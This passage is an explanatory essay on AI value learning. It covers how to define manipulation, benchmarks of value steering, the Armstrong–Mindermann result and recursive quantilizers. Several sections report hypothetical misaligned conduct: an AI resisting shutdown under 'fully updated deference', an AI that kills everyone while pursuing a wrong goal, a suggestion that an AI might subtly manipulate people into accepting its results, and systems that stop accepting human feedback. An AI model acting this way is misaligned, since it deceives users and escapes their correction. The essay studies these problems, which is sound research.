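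If the AI did this deliberately, it seems fair to call it manipulation. Designers could handle this case by judging the AI on how well her choice turns out rather than how accurate her beliefs are. That works for slot machines because everyone agrees that more money is better, but not for the woman choosing between a job in another city and staying near her elderly mother.

Another commenter proposed defining what the AI may do rather than what it may not. Computer security experts often prefer a list of permitted actions to a list of forbidden ones, because anything the designers forget is then blocked. The commenter thought explanation might be easier to specify than manipulation. For example, the AI could estimate what a person already believes and wants, then tell her whatever has the highest value of information for her, without needing to aim at any particular conclusion.

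This has problems too. A person's own estimate of what a fact is worth can't be negative, since she expects to use it well, but seeing the record of machine B's payouts would have cost her money. And an AI might tell her something true and important that only makes her sad, which seems unkind but isn't obviously manipulation. Armstrong thinks that explanation can be defined, but he isn't confident that anyone can define it in a way that excludes all manipulation.

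The commenter objected that on Armstrong's account a teacher who wants her students to understand is manipulating them, and that teachers measure understanding well enough. Armstrong answered that some religious groups do see secular schooling as indoctrination. Understanding more also tends to change people's values, for instance by making them more individualist and less respectful of tradition. He mostly likes these changes, but he sees why others don't, and he thinks we have to use some of our own values to judge what counts as manipulation. His argument doesn't prove that manipulation can't be defined. The researcher whose question had prompted the discussion said that Armstrong had shown only that naive attempts fail, which seems right.

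The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes takes the doubt further in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He argues that people's ordinary idea of manipulation depends on a mistaken picture of free will, in which nothing causes a person's will. If Bob lies to a woman about what a button does and she presses it, people attribute the action to Bob's will rather than hers and say he manipulated her. But her decisions always have earlier causes, including her biology and circumstances. Byrnes argues that the better an AI can predict her from these causes, the less sense it will make for the AI to distinguish her free choices from those that something else produced. People also tend to say "counsel" when they like an influence and "manipulation" when they don't.

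Byrnes reviews several attempts at a better definition. Max Harms, another alignment researcher, proposes comparing what a person wants with what she would have wanted if the AI had done nothing. He offers this only as a stopgap, because it penalises good advice along with manipulation. Another possible standard is the person's idealised preferences. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, but he doubts that such preferences are well defined and doesn't know how to train an AI to care about them.

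He is more attracted to an AI that gives people relevant information but doesn't care what they end up wanting. He rejects this too, because he wants advanced AI to explain new and difficult ideas, especially about AI safety, and doesn't think it can do so without caring whether people understand. It has to notice their confusions and plan how to clear them up. Since what people believe affects what they want, it is then also planning to change what they want.

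That objection is much weaker for an AI that is only asking a question. The AI can care whether the woman has understood the question without caring which answer she gives. For example, it could ask her to restate the question, and keep trying until she restates it correctly. Designers could also limit it to a few approved forms of question and randomize their order. The AI would still choose what to ask about, and many questions have to include some explanation. Even so, designers may be able to specify honest asking even if they can't specify honest explaining.

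Byrnes guesses that manipulation has no definition that will be useful for alignment. He is discussing a possible future AI modelled on the human brain, and declines to comment on language models. A commenter replied that a useful definition should exist, because an intelligent system has to split its problems into parts. If the part working on one subproblem could overwrite the goals of the others, the system would never finish anything complicated, so any capable mind should already contain some rule against manipulation between its parts. The commenter admitted that this argument doesn't identify the rule. Byrnes answered that people avoid the problem by keeping their larger goal in mind while they work on a smaller one, so there may be no separate parts that need protecting from each other.

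One can also leave manipulation undefined and train an AI to recognise what people would object to, much as a considerate friend does. Byrnes worries that people's standards can shift over time, and that an AI with other goals might slowly move them to suit those goals. He notes that people who become good at influencing others rarely think of themselves as manipulators and call what they do inspiration or leadership.

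### What tests and published standards cover

Sturgeon and colleagues have nevertheless tried to measure manipulation. Their benchmark, which also tested clarifying questions, includes 500 conversations about unusual values. A simulated user explains that she cares about something odd, such as palindromic numbers, and must choose between it and an ordinary benefit such as money. She might want to sell her car for $9,009 because the price reads the same backwards, even though someone has offered her $9,500. A model does well if it accepts her preference and helps her, and badly if it steers her towards the higher offer.

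The same 20 models, all from 2025 or earlier, averaged 41.6%, their best result on any of the benchmark's six topics. Meta's models averaged 56.2%, and the one from xAI scored 50.2%. Anthropic's models averaged only 23.3%, although they did best on the benchmark as a whole. Newer models from OpenAI, Google and Meta tended to do better than the same company's older ones.

A model with a low score isn't necessarily manipulative. If a friend said "are you sure? That's nearly $500", most people would think she was being helpful. And a model could score well just by doing as the user says. The test is useful for measuring whether a model openly pushes people towards conventional values. But an AI might pass even if it asked seductive questions to get people to adopt a convenient value, and then respected that value completely.

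Developers also publish standards for how their models should behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* summarises an early version of OpenAI's standards, which told models not to try to change anyone's mind and to ask clarifying questions when necessary. These instructions can conflict, since a question can change someone's mind. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI aims for models to help users make their own best decisions and to avoid steering them with an agenda. This aim is closer to what a value learner needs, because it concerns the AI's motive rather than the effect on the user. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI also says it won't allow anyone to use its models for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy.

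Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models includes a default that Claude should never psychologically manipulate users against their own interests, whatever instructions a business gives when it deploys Claude. The examples are false urgency, exploiting emotions, threats and dishonest persuasion. This is mainly a list of banned tactics, and it works well against a shop that wants its chatbot to frighten customers into buying. It is harder to apply when the AI is still finding out what someone's interests are. A question that pushes the woman towards the job in the city is against her interests only if she would be better off staying near her mother, which is what the AI was supposed to be asking about.

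Publishing a standard doesn't ensure that models meet it. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against their developers' published standards, using 2,360 prompts and language models as judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's constitution. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79% but did worse on some important points, including avoiding political manipulation. Anthropic's models followed the standards most closely in this audit but had the lowest scores for avoiding value manipulation in the benchmark by Sturgeon and colleagues, so the two tests evidently measure different things.

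Researchers could test more directly whether an AI chooses its questions to suit itself by having a model plan a family's meals. They would make vegetarian menus easier to arrange in some trials and meat dishes easier in others. Before planning, the model would ask the family what they wanted. If it asked "would you like to eat less meat?" more often when vegetarian menus were easier, it would be choosing the question for the answer it was likely to get.

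## Whether the instruction can be fully specified

Suppose an AI has no incentive to distort people's answers and tries to follow Armstrong's instruction to phrase its questions so that the answers approximate what an idealised version of the person would say. It asks the woman with the job offer how to weigh her career against her mother. She leans towards the job if the question mentions making the most of her talents, and towards staying if it mentions who will visit her mother. The AI should use the wording that brings her answer closer to what her idealised self would say, but it isn't clear how it could know which wording does.

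### A circular instruction

The difficulty can be set out as an argument with four steps.

1. To choose a wording because its answer will be close to her idealised preference, the AI needs a model of that preference, or of the extrapolation that leads to it.
2. If the model is good enough to predict her idealised answer, the AI learns nothing by asking.
3. If the model isn't good enough for that, the AI can't check whether a wording brings her closer to the ideal or takes her further away.
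4. If the AI asks her which extrapolation to use, it has to phrase that question too, and the same problem comes up again.

In one of Plato's dialogues, Meno asks how anyone can look for something without knowing what it is, since they wouldn't recognise it if they found it. People do find things out, so arguments of this form must fail, at least for ordinary questions.

An AI that could predict a person's idealised answer might still have reasons to ask her. It may be wrong about its accuracy, and she may care about having a say. Armstrong expects that if an AI tells people what they really prefer, they will almost inevitably say no, partly because they dislike having values imposed on them. He suggests involving them in working out the result, so that they are more willing to accept it. More worryingly, he also suggests that designers might want the AI to subtly manipulate people into accepting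 the result if they are confident it is safe. A commenter replied that people who discovered this would rebel even more and trust the AI less, which seems right.

The claim that an AI with an incomplete model can't check its wording is much weaker. A doctor can trust a thermometer without knowing the patient's temperature, because the manufacturer has tested it in melting ice and boiling water. An AI could similarly test its wordings on cases where nearly everyone agrees what the person would want, such as Fred's diamond and Lonnie's milk. Suppose that in 50 such cases, a wording that gives only an option's advantages gets the agreed answer 35 times, and one that also gives the disadvantages gets it 45 times. The AI then has some reason to treat the wordings as 70% and 90% reliable. In the first section's example, where the AI expected 6 without asking, the first wording would be worth 1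 and the second 3, which the AI can work out without knowing what she will say.

Calibration relies on the new case being like the old ones. Most of the agreed cases depend on a fact that the person lacks, so a wording that supplies missing facts will do well on them. The woman with the job offer may have all the facts but still be unsure how much prestige should count. The 50 cases can't show which wording works best for her question, because people don't agree on the answers to such questions.

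Charlie Steiner discussed this kind of leap with a commenter on his essay *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*. He imagined a program that learns to convert handwritten numbers from 0 to 20 into binary. It might convert 21 correctly, to 10101, but 33 is 100001, which needs a sixth digit that none of the examples used. The examples alone don't determine how to handle larger numbers, so the programmers have to settle that through their choice of model and training method.

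The commenter thought an AI could get this information by asking. It would find every reasonable way to generalise from what people had said, make up cases where these generalisations conflict, and ask about those cases. With today's medicine, for example, "I want to be healthy" and "I want my organs to keep working as they do now" lead to much the same recommendations. They would lead to different ones if someone could become a healthy cyborg, so the AI should ask about cyborgs.

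This is a sensible way to choose topics and greatly reduces the number of questions. But it leads the AI to ask about unfamiliar cases, where people's answers probably depend most on wording. Steiner objected that people asked about such cases make unprincipled and contradictory statements. The commenter answered that if nobody's judgement is good enough to guide an AI, nobody's is good enough to build one either. That is a fair reason to rely on human judgement at some point, but it doesn't show which of people's contradictory answers to use.

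### Recognising a good procedure

Designers might be able to recognise a good procedure for finding idealised preferences even if they couldn't recognise the preferences themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange about this between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, founder of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). The post suggests that designers who leave an AI to infer people's preferences have only "kicked the can up a meta-level", because they must now get the inference rules right the first time.

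Russell replied that nobody can guess the square root of a trillion-digit number, but a programmer can write a square-root algorithm and prove it correct. If that only moved the problem up a level, computer science would never have made any progress.

Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, but he doesn't think anyone knows such a rule. He says that if someone tries to state one in English, either it will be too vague to mean anything or he will be able to show how following it would kill people.

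The comparison with square roots supports Yudkowsky's position more than Russell's. A programmer can prove the algorithm correct because a square root has a definition that doesn't mention the algorithm. Anyone can check that 1.4142 is close to the square root of 2 by multiplying it by itself, which gives 1.99996. Idealised preferences have no such independent test. People can recognise some bad procedures, such as threatening someone or keeping her awake for three days, but several attractive ones remain. In the job example, giving the woman full information and making her more like the person she wishes she were can lead to opposite choices.

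The AI needn't keep asking her which procedure to use for ever, though. It can stop once she answers a question the same way in every wording. For example, she may give conflicting answers about the job but always say she wants to hear about both her career and her mother before deciding. If 30% of questions at each level got conflicting answers, independently of the level below, only 2.7% of cases would remain unsettled after three levels. But questions about how to ask about asking are very abstract, and people may answer them less consistently than questions about jobs. A consistent answer can also be wrong, as Lonnie's was.

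Asking can still be useful despite this argument, because an AI with a partial model can often improve its questions. But at some point it has to assume that a certain kind of answer is closer to what the person really wants, and it needs to get that assumption from somewhere.

### Why more data can't supply the assumption

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that it can't come from observation alone. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function, *R*, gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. The planner, *p*, covers all her rationality, mistakes and biases, and turns a reward function into a policy, π, which is the action she will take in each situation. An AI can observe π and has to find *p* and *R* such that

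*p*(*R*) = π.

To make the problem as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI knows the person's whole policy and can predict everything she will do. Even so, for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy, because a planner can produce the same policy for every reward function. The person's behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

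The job offer involves two actions, taking the job and staying. The woman takes the job. All four explanations in this table predict that.

| How she chooses | Value of the job | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the more valuable option | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the less valuable option | −1 | 0 |
| Takes the job whatever it is worth | 0 | 0 |
| Adds 0.5 to the job for prestige, then picks the higher total | 0.3 | 0.6 |

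An AI that accepted the first explanation would help her move. If it accepted the second or fourth, it would try to keep her at home, and if it accepted the third, it would have no reason to do either. The fourth explanation uses the earlier figures for her case, divided by ten, and treats her concern for prestige as a bias.

Asking her doesn't avoid the theorem, because her answer is also an action. If she says "I want the job", it could be because she wants it and tells the truth, or because she doesn't want it and always says the opposite of what would serve her. Almost everyone would reject the second explanation at once, but they would be relying on what they already believe about people.

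Acting without such beliefs can lead to large losses. If the AI sends her to the city and the true values are −1 for the job and 1 for staying, she loses 2, the most she could lose. If it keeps her at home and the values are the other way round, she also loses 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result of this kind, that whatever the AI does, its expected loss is at least half the maximum for some reward function.

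When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't help here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Every explanation that fits must contain enough information to produce her whole policy. The first three explanations in the table contain hardly anything else, since a few lines of code can turn any policy into a planner that always follows it, or into a reward function that scores 1 for whatever she does. They are therefore close to the shortest explanations possible.

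A sensible explanation has to include much more, such as how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. If a person's policy took 1,000 bits to describe, a silly explanation might take 1,020 and a sensible one 1,100. A standard simplicity rule halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so the silly explanation would be about a trillion trillion (2⁸⁰) times as probable as the sensible one.

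The rule also can't distinguish a sensible reward function from its opposite. If someone pursues *R* with planner *p*, her behaviour also fits the theory that she pursues −*R* with a planner that reverses the sign of its reward function and then applies *p*. The second theory needs only a couple of extra minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the silly explanations are close to the shortest. They conjecture that the sensible ones are longer, but can only argue for this informally. A programmer could also invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character, but it would then be the simplest only because the programmer had already chosen it.

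Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers have to add normative assumptions about what counts as a person's real preference, because observing her behaviour cannot supply them. They connect this with David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. Several proposals in earlier sections add such assumptions. In his model of meta-preferences, Armstrong assumes that a bias is something the person disowns, and in his one-step hypotheticals he assumes that her first reactions deserve special weight.

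People must share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about who is being irrational, but they don't share all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another experiment, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments. Even people's judgements of their own values vary with the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore don't think an AI can simply use a person's own assessment of her rationality, which is what meta-questions ask for.

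Language models may pick up many of the shared assumptions from human writing. In the discussion of *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Rohin Shah observes that developers can use a crude theory of how people give feedback to train a model that still interprets instructions much more carefully. That seems a good reason not to expect real systems to adopt the silly explanations in the table. But developers still rely on an assumption, because they have in effect chosen to go by how people usually talk about each other. Steiner points out in *New year, new research agenda post* that an AI that imitates what people say about values doesn't separate their values from their mistakes. It might not approve of the particular steps that would lead to a cure for cancer, because people wouldn't know to approve of them either.

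### A fixed starting point

Since data can't supply the assumptions, an AI could try to learn them from people's meta-preferences, but it would need further assumptions to do so. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski describes the same pattern in AI design generally. Designers can't write down a perfect goal, so they have the AI learn one, but they can't write down a perfect standard for learning it either.

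Armstrong's research agenda stops this regress with a fixed procedure for combining a person's preferences into one utility function. The AI collects the person's reactions to one-step hypotheticals, groups similar ones and extends them to new situations. It weights the resulting preferences by how strongly the person holds them and adds them up. The person's meta-preferences can then raise or lower the weights.

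The woman with the job offer valued its prestige at 5, the work at 3 and staying near her mother at 6. If her wish to care less about prestige is strong enough to halve its weight, the job is worth 2.5 + 3 = 5.5 and she should stay. If the wish is weaker and reduces it by only a fifth, the job is worth 4 + 3 = 7 and she should go. Taking the strength of the wish into account improves on Armstrong's earlier model, in which higher-level preferences always overrode lower-level ones, so even a vague meta-preference would override a strong love for a particular person.

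She may also have preferences about the procedure, such as wanting simple principles to count for more. The AI first combines these meta-preferences by the standard method, even if they conflict with it, and only then lets them change anything. Each meta-preference can affect only the preferences below it. Without that restriction, "simple preferences should count double" could apply to itself, since it is simple. Its weight would double, which would strengthen the doubling, and so on without end. Armstrong admits he hasn't found a general way to handle preferences that refer to themselves.

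The procedure doesn't have to identify the one right wording. If the woman reacts differently to a question about her talents and one about her mother's visitors, the procedure includes both reactions in the total. But the designers still have to decide which questions count and how to compare the strength of different reactions. Armstrong calls some of his choices arbitrary. He compares himself to someone designing a Formula One car who starts with four wheels, a cockpit and a motor and lets an AI finish the design. He hopes the details won't matter much, because he wants an adequate result rather than an ideal one.

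An adequate result is considerably easier to get than an ideal one, because the AI only has to avoid phrasing questions in ways that lead to terrible outcomes, and people agree about those much more than about ideal ones. Armstrong imagines an AI that ends all meaningful human contact because contact is sometimes painful. People can see that they don't want this, so a very intelligent AI should see it too.

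A commenter noticed a gap in this argument. If the procedure is separate from the AI that carries out its results, the AI's intelligence can't correct a bad procedure. Armstrong replied that the intelligence would help the AI approximate the procedure when it couldn't carry it out exactly. The designers would still need another reason to think the procedure itself was good, and he said this needed more research. He estimated a little over a 10% chance that his route would make safe AI possible, and a 95% chance that some of his ideas would be very useful for other methods.

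Steiner is sympathetic but expects the scheme to handle meta-preferences badly, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them. He compares its separate short questions to "amnesiac single-shot modules". Someone might say one day that simple principles matter most and the next day that exceptions do, and nothing in the scheme would explain how both statements came from the same person. He would rather have the AI build an explicit model of that person to keep their judgements consistent.

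### No fixed level

In Demski's recursive quantilizers, question-answering systems help choose their own successors, and people can correct every level. The designers supply the first range of candidates and the first method of scoring them.

The scheme tries to combine obedience with interpretation. At the first stage, the AI takes people's feedback literally, so people can always rule out a system by objecting to what it does. Later systems can interpret the feedback more freely. For instance, a woman who has just argued with her mother might tell the AI, "Never ask about my mother." The first system would obey exactly, while a later one might work out that she meant "not today".

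A quantilizer limits the harm a flawed score can do by picking at random from the best-scoring fraction *q* of candidates. If a fraction *c* of all candidates would be catastrophic, the chance of picking one is at most *c*/*q*. With one catastrophic candidate in 10,000 and a random choice from the top 1%, the limit is 0.0001/0.01, or 1%. But Demski's scheme repeats the process many times, and after 100 such stages the limits add up to 100%, so they no longer provide any protection.

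Demski suggests requiring each new system to be better than the last and perhaps to have only half the risk. The total risk would then be at most 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on, which stays below 2% however many stages there are. But earlier systems have to estimate the risk, and one bad estimate could lead to a catastrophe. If a stage produces a poor scoring method or a poor range of candidates, nothing guarantees that the next will correct it. The first systems must therefore be good enough to improve themselves in the right direction. Demski recognises that this depends heavily on the range of candidates the designers start with, and he came to doubt that quantilizers were the right place to start.

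In practice, people would also add feedback as the system developed. Demski worries that a partly developed system might stop accepting their feedback on important matters because it was confident that they were mistaken.

Shah asked what would happen if people couldn't give useful feedback above, say, the fifth level. Demski answered that the system should reason as if it had received the feedback people would give with more working memory, as long as actual people would endorse those with more memory as better reasoners. But this describes an idealised preference, so the system would need to know how extra memory would change people's judgements, which is very close to the problem it was supposed to solve.

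Shah doubts that anyone needs a method that works for arbitrarily capable AI. He would use a fixed method that works for now, watch for signs of failure, and improve it before building anything more powerful. For example, an AI could fall back on a safe default whenever it met a situation that wasn't on an approved list, and people could gradually lengthen the list. Demski replies that even an AI only slightly cleverer than any human could cause serious harm if its values were a little wrong, perhaps by steering alignment research in particular directions.

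Shah's approach seems more practical for an AI that asks questions. Designers could approve certain questions about everyday purchases, see whether people stood by the results, and only later allow questions about careers. Demski's reply is a good reason to approve new questions slowly, because people may not notice when an AI has influenced the answers they stand by.

### Whether there is anything to check against

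Steiner writes that people are physical systems "without any platonic essence of Value floating around", so designers have to choose how to model them. Once designers have chosen a procedure for learning values and a model of the person, he thinks there are no further "actual preferences" for the AI to check its results against. In his view, the AI should do its best to model people as they want to be modelled.

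If Steiner is right, the circular argument rests partly on a mistake. It assumes that the woman already has an idealised preference, and that wordings lead her closer to it or further away. On his view, the procedure helps determine what that preference is. An AI should therefore ask whether she would want it to rely on a wording, rather than whether the wording is correct.

This fits her uncertainty about prestige better than it fits Lonnie's thirst. Any sensible model of Lonnie implies that he should drink water, so for practical purposes the AI has a right answer to find. Her case is harder because several models fit her equally well, but she can still object to one of them. She might say that she doesn't want the AI to treat her ambition as an illness. That objection is evidence even if she has no finished set of values.

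Steiner jokingly acknowledges that it would be bad publicity to begin every explanation of his view by saying that people have no actual preferences, so the AI will just learn something adequate. Armstrong proposed saying instead that people have no *consistent* preferences. The two largely agree, since Armstrong speaks of synthesising a person's values rather than discovering them.

Steiner's scheme also needs a starting point. He lists problems that are practically impossible to solve at present, including how to choose the first rules for rating models of people and how to decide which apparent preferences the AI should treat as biases from the start. He would let the AI revise these choices step by step, but two AIs that started with different lists of biases might never agree.

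### Learning to do philosophy

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophical problems in AI alignment, objected that Armstrong's synthesis skips the hardest part. Armstrong thought standard machine learning should be able to extend people's preferences to new situations. Dai's example was his own wish for positive conscious experiences to exist. To apply it everywhere, an AI would have to judge whether any given physical system contains a mind having such an experience, and nobody knows how to do that.

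Dai thinks people extend their values to such cases by doing philosophy. If researchers understood what doing philosophy involves, they might be able to teach it to an AI.

Armstrong conceded that machine learning couldn't yet do this. He placed the problem in an earlier part of his agenda, on connecting people's concepts to things in the world, where an AI would use the other ideas that people associate with a word. For example, people who want "natural" food often want it to be healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and these ideas are easier to apply to new products than "natural" is.

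That method seems reasonable for food, but it is likely to fail for consciousness. People associate being conscious with having a brain, talking about one's feelings and avoiding injury. In people these go together, but a computer program might talk about its feelings without having a brain. The AI would have to know which association mattered. Asking someone "is this program happy?" wouldn't help much, because they have no way of working out the answer, however the question is worded.

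Dai raised a related problem about meta-preferences. The philosopher William MacAskill presumably wants to work out his values by doing philosophy, so an AI that took this wish seriously would have to learn from him how to do philosophy. Armstrong said one could run a simulation of MacAskill until it found a good method. He expected his own scheme to produce a less satisfying result, which MacAskill would find understandable but untidy.

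Other people have meta-preferences that Dai considers terrible, and even careful thinkers disagree. If there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone wants, at most one of their conclusions can be right, and Armstrong's scheme might permanently lock in the wrong ones. Armstrong thinks such facts are unlikely to exist and asks people who believe in them to define their terms and start proving their claims. Dai would prefer not to bet the future on either view. He has a small hope that people will find a method for philosophy that seems clearly right to most of those who understand it, as happened with mathematics and science.

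The objection is convincing for an AI that will shape the distant future, but it applies much less to one that helps a woman choose a job. Neither she nor the AI needs a theory of consciousness to make a reasonable decision. A commenter also pointed out that even people who wanted to teach an AI philosophy would eventually have to decide that some method was good enough and hand over to it.

### When an AI has nothing left to learn

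An AI asks questions because it is uncertain, and some researchers hope that the same uncertainty will make it let people switch it off. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, an AI thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, and it begins making blue paperclips. When its programmer shouts and reaches for the off switch, the AI concludes that people don't want blue paperclips, but it can't tell which of the other two they want.

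If the right product is worth 10, a guess is now worth 5 on average. The AI should let people switch it off if it expects them to achieve 7, by its own measure, without it.

Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute noticed that the AI would do better to resist, find out whether people want red paperclips or yellow staples, and then make the right ones. If finding out lowers its utility by 1, the AI expects a utility of 9. In this problem, called fully updated deference, an AI that defers to people only because it has something to learn from them will stop once it has learned it. It can also predict this, so it has a reason to start protecting itself right away.

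The AI's plan would be good for people if one of its three theories were right. But suppose it has correctly learned to care about people's favourite colour and wrongly learned to care about paperclips. It asks what their favourite colour is, they truthfully answer "red", and it kills everyone and fills the universe with red paperclips. The question was clear, but it didn't address the AI's mistake, which was caring about paperclips.

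Russell objected that an AI could become certain of such a bad goal only if its designers had given the right goal a probability of zero at the start. Otherwise, it would gradually move towards the right goal, and in the meantime it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. If the designers left out the right goal but included one that provided 99.9% of its benefit, people would probably still do far better than they could by themselves.

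Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops asking when it no longer expects further evidence to be worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain. He thinks any rule people currently know how to state would leave it with a goal far from human values at that point. Astral Codex Ten sees the main disagreement as whether an AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct, and declines to say who is right.

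Armstrong and Mindermann's result supports Yudkowsky on this point. Giving the right goal some probability isn't enough if a wrong goal predicts the same behaviour. Suppose an AI gives equal probability to two explanations of why the woman takes the job. Staying is worth 0.6 to her under both. Under the first, she chooses well, and the job is worth 0.8. Under the second, prestige distorts her choice, and the job is worth 0.3. Both predict that she will take the job, so the AI learns nothing about which is right when she does. On average, it still values the job at 0.55 and staying at 0.6, so it will try to keep her at home.

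The AI could ask whether she wants prestige to count. Her reply will help only if the AI already assumes that such replies reveal which explanation is right. Russell's hope is reasonable if the AI starts with a good assumption of this kind, but otherwise it may treat every objection she makes as another effect of prestige.

Designers could instead require the AI to get permission before any step that people can't undo, even when it knows the user so well that it expects to learn nothing from the answer. But the request still has to be worded, and an AI that has already decided what is best for the user has a reason to choose the wording most likely to get a "yes", so it would be safer for someone else to write the request.
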